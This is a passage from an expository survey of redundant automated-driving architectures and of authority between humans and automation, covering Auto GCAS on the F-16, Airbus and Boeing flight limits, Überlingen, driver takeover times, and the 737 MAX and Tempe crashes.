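Drago and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the study. In the model, parts are never repaired and fail at a constant rate, so they do not age. The model omits the delay between a fault and its detection. The parameter values are preliminary estimates agreed with the industry working group, and all complex parts have the same failure rate because no reliable data distinguish them. Nobody has checked the results against real vehicles, and they apply only to motorway driving. The rankings are therefore more useful than any individual percentage.

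The model leaves out repair, which biases the comparison against designs that keep driving. If a triple-redundant car loses a channel and drives ten more hours to reach a workshop, the chance that another channel fails on the way is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour × 10 hours, or one in 5,000. In this model, driving on is far safer than an immediate last-resort stop, which fails about one time in seven. It may also be safer than a controlled stop in a live traffic lane, although the model counts every controlled stop as safe, wherever the car comes to rest.

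Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2019) examined such a time limit in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*. A fault tree traces a system failure back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. A dynamic fault tree also represents spares that run only when needed and the order in which failures occur. The researchers, from BMW and RWTH Aachen University, used illustrative failure rates that do not describe any BMW system.

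Over 10,000 hours, triple redundancy led to unsafe guidance in 1.6% of cases. A main path checked against a separate safety path did so in 1.0%, as did a main path with a standby fallback. When the main and safety paths shared one computer, the figure rose to 6.0%. This ranking broadly agrees with the newer study, where the doer/checker/fallback designs had good safety results. However, the two studies define failure differently. In this one, the triple-redundant system fails as soon as two of its paths fail.

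If the car with separate main and safety paths could drive for at most an hour after losing a path, its lifetime chance of failing during such an hour was about one in 23 million. But its total chance of failure stayed at about 1.0% with or without the limit, because nearly all failures happened without an earlier degraded stage. Better detection or more reliable shared parts would therefore have helped more than a shorter trip. The four actuators, all of which had to work, would alone account for about 0.4 percentage points of the total.

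*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) expresses the importance of detection in one formula:

hazard rate ≈ fault rate × (1 − share of faults the monitor catches) + failure rate of the monitor's hardware

The framework's target is fewer than 10⁻⁷ hazardous failures per flight hour. With a fault rate of 10⁻⁵, chosen here to match the car study, the monitor would have to catch more than 99% of faults even if its own hardware never failed.

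The choice between stopping and continuing also affects how much hardware a car needs. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, modelled a car with eight sensors and removed them one at a time. If the car had to keep driving after a sensor fault, the removals caused 292 additional failures to meet the requirements for sensing in a particular direction. If it only had to stop safely, they caused 73. The inputs are synthetic. The cost estimates leave out towing and interrupted trips, so they understate what stopping costs.

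### When voting is worse than one channel

In *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022) also found that a redundant system can become less reliable than a single-channel one. This happened partway through the service life of a system that needed two of three sensors and two of three processors. They used a Markov model, which calculates how likely a system is to be in each possible state over time. As in the newer study, the model had constant failure rates and no repair.

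The reason is easiest to see for the processors alone. If each still works with probability R, at least two of three work with probability 3R² − 2R³, which is greater than R only while R is above one half. At the study's processor failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, R falls to one half after about 6,900 hours. After that, a group of three is more likely to have lost at least two processors than a single-processor system is to have lost its only one.

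With four processors, any two of which are enough, the same calculation gives a crossover at about 14,600 hours. Julitz and colleagues recommend that future research focus more on such systems, but leave open whether the gain in reliability justifies the extra cost. A later fault-tree study, *Computer-Aided Design of Fault-Tolerant Hardware Architectures for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), also found that designs with four parallel lines can give suitable results against the targets in ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard. The advantage of four processors depends on being able to identify the faulty ones, because two wrong processors that agree can tie with two correct ones.

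These calculations measure whether enough parts still work. A car that has lost its majority of working channels may still stop safely, so a design whose reliability falls below the single-channel curve is not necessarily more dangerous. Regular repair would also keep R well above one half.

### Driving errors without a broken part

All these models start with a component failure, but many dangerous driving errors happen when every component works as designed. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of occasions when the automated system was switched off during supervised road tests. Faults caused 14% of these events, and limits in the system's abilities, such as a failure to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual situation, caused 69%. The reports analysed date from 2021, so the shares may have changed.

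Hanselaar and colleagues compared several designs in a driving simulator at speeds of 29 to 90 km/h. Their own design, the Safety Shell, runs two or three complete driving channels that check one another's plans. It calculates how long the car can follow the current plan before hard braking would come too late, and gives the preferred channel that long to correct itself. If the channel does not, the car switches to another that can continue the trip, and makes an emergency stop only if none can.

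The table shows what happened when a channel failed to detect a pedestrian or vehicle, and when the second channel falsely detected a pedestrian.

| Design | Main channel misses the object | Main and second channels both miss it | Second channel sees a nonexistent pedestrian in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | Always collided | Always collided | Not affected |
| Monitor with emergency braking | Always avoided a collision but never finished the trip | Always collided | Braked hard and never finished |
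| One planner that avoids objects seen by either channel | Always finished | Always collided | Always finished |
| Three perception systems and one planner | Never collided; finished half the trips | Never collided; finished half the trips | Braked hard and never finished |
| Safety Shell with two channels | Always finished | Always collided | Always finished |
| Safety Shell with three channels | Always finished | Always finished | Always finished |

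The results suggest that a second channel able to drive may let a car complete its trip safely when a simple monitor would brake hard. A monitor that can only stop the car also causes an unnecessary stop with every false detection.

The perfect score for three channels depends on the researchers' choice to leave the third channel free of the error that affected the other two, so it could always detect the object. In real cars, three perception systems trained on similar data might all miss the same pedestrian. Hanselaar and colleagues knew of no method for measuring how much the unknown weaknesses of different channels overlap, so they could not say how many channels a car should have.

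## Automation that overrides a human pilot

The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters in 2014. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Typical causes are disorientation in cloud, fixation on a target, and blackouts when a hard turn drains blood from the pilot's brain. Unlike a monitor that brakes a driverless car, Auto GCAS overrides a trained pilot, who may have a good reason for flying low and who can switch the system off.

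### How Auto GCAS works

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe a cycle that repeats throughout the flight:

1. The navigation system places the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery were needed now.
3. It builds a profile of the ground near that path, with a margin for errors in the map, the sensors and the prediction.
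4. As long as the path clears the profile, the pilot flies as usual. When the two touch, the autopilot takes over.
5. The autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5g, five times the force of gravity.
6. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the pilot gets control back.

This is the simulated-backup method of runtime assurance, with a person as the main controller. Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as a recovery approaches. The F-22 has a simpler version, which enforces a minimum altitude the pilot sets beforehand.

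Auto GCAS made its best-known rescue on 5 May 2016, during a training flight with the Arizona Air National Guard. A foreign student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8g. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) reports that the student's F-16 fell from 17,000 feet with its afterburner on and its nose 55 degrees below the horizon. The instructor, flying another F-16, radioed "recover" three times. At about 8,700 feet and 650 knots, Auto GCAS rolled the student's aircraft upright and began to pull up.

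At that speed and angle, the F-16 was losing about 900 feet a second. A 5g pull would use up roughly 3,800 feet, and half a second of rolling would use up another 450. These estimates fit Shapiro's account in *Point of Recovery*, in which the aircraft dropped to just under 4,400 feet. A warning would not have helped, because such blackouts last 12 seconds on average, followed by another 15 seconds of recovery, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

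Ocho woke during the manoeuvre. Ocho told Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, about hearing the instructor, being confused for a second, seeing the ground and pulling up. The automatic recovery had begun before Ocho pulled up.

### Why avoiding the ground comes last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the ground.

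"Do no harm" means that the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable. Under the requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list, the system must stay inactive if a part it depends on has failed, during aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. "Do not impede" means pilots can fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation without interruption. The system also stays inactive during landings.

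The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a page by developers of open-source versions of the system for other aircraft, explains why preventing collisions ranks last among the system's priorities. If the system is unsure and does nothing, the pilot is no worse off than without it. An unwanted recovery might distract or disorient the pilot, and pilots who experience many of them will turn the system off.

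Pilots switching a system off can easily reduce protection more than a cautious trigger does. The designers of Auto GCAS expected it to prevent about 98% of the ground collisions seen in the past. If pilots switched it off on one flight in ten, protection would fall by almost 10 percentage points, about five times the 2% that the system was already expected to miss.

Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at their own comfort limit to establish what counts as a nuisance activation. They rated their anxiety afterwards, which helped the researchers spot recoveries that had started earlier or later than intended. The tests measured nuisance in time, whereas earlier work had used height above the ground. Pilots accepted a recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull would clear the ground. The pull also had to be hard, because a gentle one must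 begin earlier, when the pilot may still see no need for it.

Those 1.5 seconds also have to cover every error in the map, the sensors and the predicted path. In Ocho's dive, the aircraft would lose about 1,350 feet of height in that time.

The limit also explains why the designers automated the recovery. An alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react to a warning and start a proper recovery, so a useful warning has to come at least half a second too early. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can avoid nuisance warnings. Their conclusion may be too strict, since a pilot might tolerate an early warning more readily than an early takeover. The US Navy's system for older F/A-18 Hornets warns first and takes over only if the pilot does not respond. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) reports 16 flights flown to look for false warnings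 and recoveries, and only minor anomalies across the whole test programme.

### Test results and the count of saves

Shapiro reports that the Air Force's tests, which ended in 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. (Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, puts the number of recoveries above 2,000.) With no failures in 1,670 attempts, the failure rate under similar conditions is probably below 0.2%. But test crews set up these dives deliberately, so the result is weak evidence of how often the system would stay inactive in a real emergency.

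Fabara counts 34 F-16 ground collisions and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004, before Auto GCAS entered service. Niedober and colleagues cite a 2005–06 study for the US Defense Department, which found that the rate of such accidents had not changed despite numerous ground-warning systems. A version of Auto GCAS had worked in the early 1990s, but the programme stalled. When the Air Force physician Pete Mapes reviewed the evidence in 2003, the earlier accident analysis lacked the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. Mapes added them and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated.

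In November 2022, the Air Force's chief of aviation safety said that 15 people were alive because of the system (Cremedas, 2022, *Software Saves Lives*). The article lists 11 F-16s saved since 2014 and three F-22 incidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots in 11 F-16s, which agrees with the total of 15 if the three F-22 pilots are added. Lockheed Martin, one of the developers, gives 13 pilots and 12 F-16s on its *Auto GCAS* page. The Aviationist also gives 12 F-16s, citing a 2022 Air Force figure, so the lower counts may predate one rescue.

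Calling an incident a save means judging what would have happened without the automation. The case for Ocho is strong, because the aircraft would have lost another 900 feet during the pilot's single second of confusion after waking. The F-22 cases are less clear. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. In a disputed case from 2016, a disoriented pilot was descending through 1,540 feet over water when an alert sounded, and then recovered without any automatic manoeuvre. At that rate of descent, the aircraft was about ten seconds from the water, and it is unclear whether the pilot would have noticed in time without the alert.

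A count of saves also leaves out unneeded activations, accidents in which the system was off or inactive, and any extra risks that pilots take because they feel protected. It doesn't account for flying hours either, the same gap that Mapes found in the earlier analysis. An accident rate would be better evidence. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s have had no ground collisions in more than eight years since the system was installed. At the 1992–2004 rate, there would have been about 21 in eight years, although the fleet has changed and, according to Popular Science, only about two-thirds of F-16s had the system. If accident records confirm that there were no collisions, that is much stronger evidence than the 15 rescues.

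### Nuisance activations in light aircraft

A fighter can almost always avoid the ground by climbing. Light aircraft climb poorly, but they fly slowly enough to turn in a small space, because turn radius grows with the square of speed. At a 45-degree bank, the radius is about 270 metres at 100 knots and more than four kilometres at 400 knots. Ground-avoidance systems for light aircraft therefore choose between at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn.

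*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluated a NASA design tuned for a light aircraft. The system prevented 98.5% of ground collisions in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. The paper also tested it on recorded position data from more than 8,000 real flights. In over 30% of those flights, the system would have activated unnecessarily at least once, especially near airports.

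The recordings covered a little over 3,000 hours, so a pilot could expect an unneeded activation about once every hour and a quarter of flight. The protection rate is close to the 98% expected of the fighter system, but few pilots would leave such a system on, so it would be of little practical use until further tuning reduces the nuisance rate.

In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) tried to build the nuisance requirement into the control law. Their design uses a safety filter on the aircraft's height instead of simulating the recovery path, and adjusts how sharply the filter acts according to pitch, bank and speed. It is meant to produce a recovery that uses the strongest permitted pull and just reaches a buffer 100 metres above the ground. A second filter keeps the recovery from stalling or overstressing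 the aircraft.

In simulation, the design saved an F-16 in 849 of 850 random dives. The one failed dive began at 1,121 metres, with the aircraft 65 degrees nose-down, banked at 97 degrees and travelling at 330 metres per second. A rough calculation suggests that few designs could have saved it. Even with the wings already level, a 9g pull-up would have taken about 770 metres of altitude, leaving about 350 metres, or little more than a second of descent, to roll upright and build up the pull.

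"Nuisance-free" has a narrow meaning here. All 850 runs began in a dive over flat ground, so they tested whether the recoveries were late and hard enough. They did not measure how often the design would interrupt ordinary flying, which is where the light-aircraft system did badly. Altunkaya and Özkol also acknowledge that the design needs testing over real terrain. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies the same general kind of filter to the VISTA F-16, a test aircraft.

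### Pilots' views on override and trust

Pilots wanted final authority over their aircraft, so the F-16 test team at first let them override Auto GCAS at any time. According to a summary by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, flight tests and discussions with F-22 test pilots changed the team's view. Mark Skoog, an engineer on the programme, said that overriding the autopilot in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet. An aircraft in a dive like Ocho's travels 270 feet in that time.

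The team therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery, which makes it hard to interfere by accident. The pilot can still pull harder, up to the limit set by the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The pilot can also easily cancel the recovery, either with a switch at the base of the control stick or by pushing on the stick with 19 pounds of force.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 test pilots about their trust in the system. The most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, the arrowheads that let them anticipate a recovery, and a manoeuvre that matched their training. In a related survey, 65% of test pilots and 80% of the system's engineers preferred a level of automation at which the computer does the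 whole job and then tells the person what it did.

These people had tested or built the system, so their answers may not reflect the views of ordinary squadron pilots. But acceptance seems to have spread. An Air Force safety engineer told Cremedas that pilots who once disliked the idea of a computer flying their aircraft were now asking when they would get the system.

Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might fly more aggressively if they believe the system will always save them, and might use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can get. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports a related warning from a US safety committee that civilian pilots' overreliance on autopilot and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal collisions with the ground.

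### Airbus's hard limits and Boeing's soft ones

Since airliner manufacturers began putting computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, they have disagreed about whether the pilot should have final authority. On an Airbus A320 in normal operation, the computers do not let the pilot bank beyond 67 degrees, exceed 2.5g or stall the aircraft, however far the pilot moves the stick. On a Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the aircraft goes past a limit, such as 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed it.

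Hard limits help a frightened pilot. An Airbus pilot escaping terrain can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly all the lift the wing can produce without worrying about a stall. A pilot without that protection has to judge by feel how far the stick can go back before the wing stalls.

Advocates of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled about 5g to recover, twice the A320's limit. The aircraft was damaged but landed safely. It was an older design without computers that enforced flight limits. A hard limit on g-force might have prevented the recovery, although hard limits on bank and angle of attack might also have prevented the fall.

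A stronger argument against hard limits is that they rely on sensors, which can fail. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in similar positions over Spain. The computers rejected the one correct sensor, calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and lowered its nose. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent, and they had to hold the stick back until they removed the limit by switching off part of the air-data system. Boeing is known for soft limits but made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX. Crews in the 737 MAX accidents fought automatic trim commands based on one faulty sensor.

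Accident rates cannot easily settle the argument, because both companies' modern airliners are very safe and differ in many other ways.

### Conflicting instructions at Überlingen

It can also be unclear whether a machine or a person outside the aircraft has authority. The traffic-alert and collision avoidance systems (TCAS) on two airliners exchange signals so that, when the aircraft come too close, one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

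On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of the warning equipment. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the same crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the 757 crew received one to descend.

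The 757 crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction without knowing about the TCAS commands. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. German investigators later found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same source of instructions. By overriding TCAS, the Tupolev crew also removed the 757's protection, which depended on the Tupolev climbing while the 757 descended.

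The rules now give TCAS priority over the controller. *Appreciating Value* (Rosenkrans, 2011) describes US guidance under which pilots must never manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction, though warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over TCAS. Newer TCAS software can reverse its instructions if one aircraft moves the wrong way. Pilots may still disobey TCAS. Rosenkrans reports that they had ignored most initial instructions to climb when they were descending, or the reverse, so designers made such instructions less frequent.

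### Who should have final authority

The best general rule is to give authority to the pilot or the automation, whichever is more likely to be right when they disagree. Auto GCAS satisfies this rule because it acts so late that a pilot who is aware of the ground will normally have pulled up already. If the aircraft is still diving, that is evidence that the pilot is unaware or unconscious. The light-aircraft system does not satisfy the rule, because real ground collisions are so rare that, with unneeded activations on over 30% of flights, the pilot would be right in almost every disagreement.

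Whether automation should override the pilot therefore depends more on its nuisance rate than on a general preference for human or machine control. It could be reasonable to give a system that authority after better tuning, but not on an aircraft with less reliable sensors.

A disoriented pilot can use the F-16's cancel switch to stop a recovery that is working, but removing the switch would leave a pilot with no defence against a corrupted terrain map or navigation fault that the system had not detected. Locking out small stick movements while keeping a deliberate cancel action is a reasonable compromise, because the pilot needs a definite reason to intervene but does not have to be right about everything.

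When there is more time, the pilot can keep final authority without having to act immediately. Garmin's Autoland is an emergency system that finds an airport and lands a light aircraft by itself. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes its first real use, in December 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure near Denver. The two pilots put on oxygen masks and let the system land, and the aircraft's owner said they were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still reported only that one real activation.

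## Humans who must override automation

A human override helps only if the person can complete it before harm occurs. The pilots who let Autoland fly their King Air had time to watch it and were ready to step in. A driver who takes over from a partly automated car may have only a few seconds, and a crew fighting a faulty flight control may not know what is wrong.

### The steps of an override

A human override has five steps. The person has to notice a problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and act, and the machine then has to respond. The override succeeds only if:

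time to notice + diagnose + decide + act + time for the machine to respond < time left before harm

Research on cars usually measures the first four steps together as the takeover time, which runs from the warning to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way. The time budget runs from the warning until the car would reach the hazard at its current speed. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines the takeover buffer as the time budget minus the takeover time. A positive buffer does not guarantee safety, because the car still needs time to brake or steer.

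Suppose a car at 120 km/h warns its driver seven seconds before it would hit an obstacle. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs about 93 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.8 seconds at its original speed. That leaves the driver 4.2 seconds for the first four steps. Liang and colleagues list an experiment with the same speed and warning time in which young drivers in dense traffic took an average of 3.5 seconds (standard deviation 1.2 seconds).

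The average driver would therefore stop in time. But takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, and if the times follow a log-normal distribution, roughly one driver in four would brake too late. Braking at 8 m/s² would reduce that share to about one in nine, and some drivers could steer around the obstacle instead.

### Takeover times in experiments

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest early synthesis, covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, and the standard deviation was 1.45 seconds, which measures variation between experimental conditions rather than individual drivers. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

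The table shows what happened when a study changed one condition and kept the others the same.

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Driver holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic present* | 0.49 s slower |
| Visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| A warning instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
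| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s faster |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of sight alone* | 1.41 s faster |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time to do so, partly because they use the extra time to check their mirrors and adjust their posture. A fast takeover can therefore be a bad sign, since it often comes with hard braking or a sharp swerve. The average takeover times exclude drivers who never responded. Conditions that raised the average also tended to widen the spread, so they probably delayed the slowest drivers most. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

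Later work has focused on how much warning drivers need. The experiments that Liang and colleagues reviewed led to recommendations of 5 to 15 seconds. In one of them, drivers at 60 km/h took over in an average of 2.1 seconds after a 3-second warning, 3.0 after a 7-second warning and 3.1 after a 15-second warning. Most of the extra warning time therefore remained as a buffer after the driver had taken over. Manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers in real cars gave a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds, probably because trained test drivers were already watching the road.

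*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes a simulator experiment with 57 drivers. Each driver took over from the automation nine times at 100 km/h, always with a seven-second warning, and had to pull out around a collision ahead. In denser traffic, drivers came closer to hitting something, braked harder and steered more sharply. A memory task before the warning also brought them closer to a collision but did not significantly change how hard they braked.

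Drivers did best when they had about five to six seconds left after responding to the warning. Adding this buffer to the average response time of 2.72 seconds suggests a warning of eight to nine seconds, or 10 to 11 seconds for a driver who needs five seconds to respond. However, every driver received the same seven-second warning, so only those who reacted quickly had long buffers. They may also have been better drivers, in which case a longer warning would help slow drivers less than these results suggest.

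*Highly automated driving* (2025) found that working memory was the main determinant of whether a driver took over successfully. In a simulator study of 32 people, *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the variety of side tasks and frequent switching between them also affected performance.

Some cars give far less warning than is recommended in any of these experiments. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two real cars in situations where their steering systems let them drift out of lane. On average, one warned the driver 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Both times are shorter than the fastest average in the 2019 analysis, so a driver who waited for the warning would almost certainly be too late.

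### Takeovers on ordinary roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. The cars had Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Removing planned turns, lane changes and stops at junctions left 6,206 events. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off.

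The car took longer to respond. In 2,031 events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

This suggests that a car should not withdraw its collision protection as soon as the driver touches the controls. It does not show that taking over made the situation worse, because drivers tend to intervene when a gap is already shrinking, and the gap might have shrunk further without them. The drivers may not be typical, because the recordings came from users of openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners install themselves. However, factory systems were driving in about two-thirds of the clips.

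### Vigilance, automation bias and Bainbridge's argument

All these times hold only if the person can respond, but people are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, a task modelled on radar work. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour, a decline called vigilance loss.

People become worse at monitoring automation as it becomes more reliable, because they detect failures less well when failures are rare. Researchers call this automation complacency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, reviews the research on this effect.

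Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output over other evidence. A person may miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, or follow a wrong instruction even though the instruments contradict it. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people with an imperfect automated aid were more likely than people without one to miss events that the aid failed to report.

Automation can erode the skills operators need to override it, as Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. But manual skill fades without practice, and so does the detailed knowledge of a process that people gain by controlling it. The operator therefore takes over out of practice, just when the process is behaving abnormally and demands more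 skill than usual.

Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant may cope because they learned their skills before it was automated, but their successors will not have that experience. If designers choose a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions in real time. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

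Automation can still make a system safer overall. If failures become ten times rarer and the operator misses twice the proportion of them, accidents fall to a fifth of their former rate. But it is a mistake to assume that the operator will keep catching the same proportion of failures as before.

### The 737 MAX accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tend to push the nose up when the wing meets the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the original version worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to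 activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated as the nose lifted. The airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed, so the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's speed and altitude. After the crew retracted the flaps, the automatic trim system, MCAS, moved the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again.

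The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each input, but the last few only partly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died.

A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They noticed the aircraft repeatedly trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When the captain reconnected it, the problem returned, so the crew disconnected it again and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After the accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instructed crews to use these switches and leave the electric trim disconnected until landing.

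On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS moved the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed this. The captain fully countered the second input, but the aircraft was still out of trim. Flight data indicate that the crew then used the cutout switches. This stopped MCAS but did not undo the trim it had already applied, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. They could still trim with a hand-operated wheel, but it is hard to turn at high speed.

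Two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact suggest that the crew had reconnected the system. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

The two accident crews had trouble at different steps of the override. The Lion Air crew noticed the movements and countered them, but did not carry out the procedure that would have stopped them. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the right switches, but the aircraft remained hard to control.

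Boeing assumed, consistent with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise unwanted trim, act at once to reduce the force on the controls and follow a memorised procedure. On this basis, it classed unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate a failed sensor, so the test pilots did not face a stick shaker or disagreeing instruments.

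The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. A single faulty sensor both activated MCAS and set off alarms that made the problem harder to diagnose, so the crew were not the independent layer of protection they were supposed to be. This is a common-cause failure like those that limit the benefit of duplicating valves, except that one of the affected layers was human. Only one of the three crews recovered. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they fit poorly with the assumption that pilots would respond immediately and correctly.

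The FAA approved a redesign of MCAS in November 2020. The system now compares the two sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column alone. The FAA also required an alert when the sensors disagree, revised procedures and new training. European regulators also let crews silence a false stick shaker.

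Switching MCAS off when the sensors disagree is fail-safe because the aircraft can fly safely without it. A failed sensor can still cause several false alarms at once, but the crew should no longer have to counteract MCAS trim inputs while handling them.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to catch the system's mistakes. The NTSB used the car's data and video to reconstruct the last six seconds before the crash.

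| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the class repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
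| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

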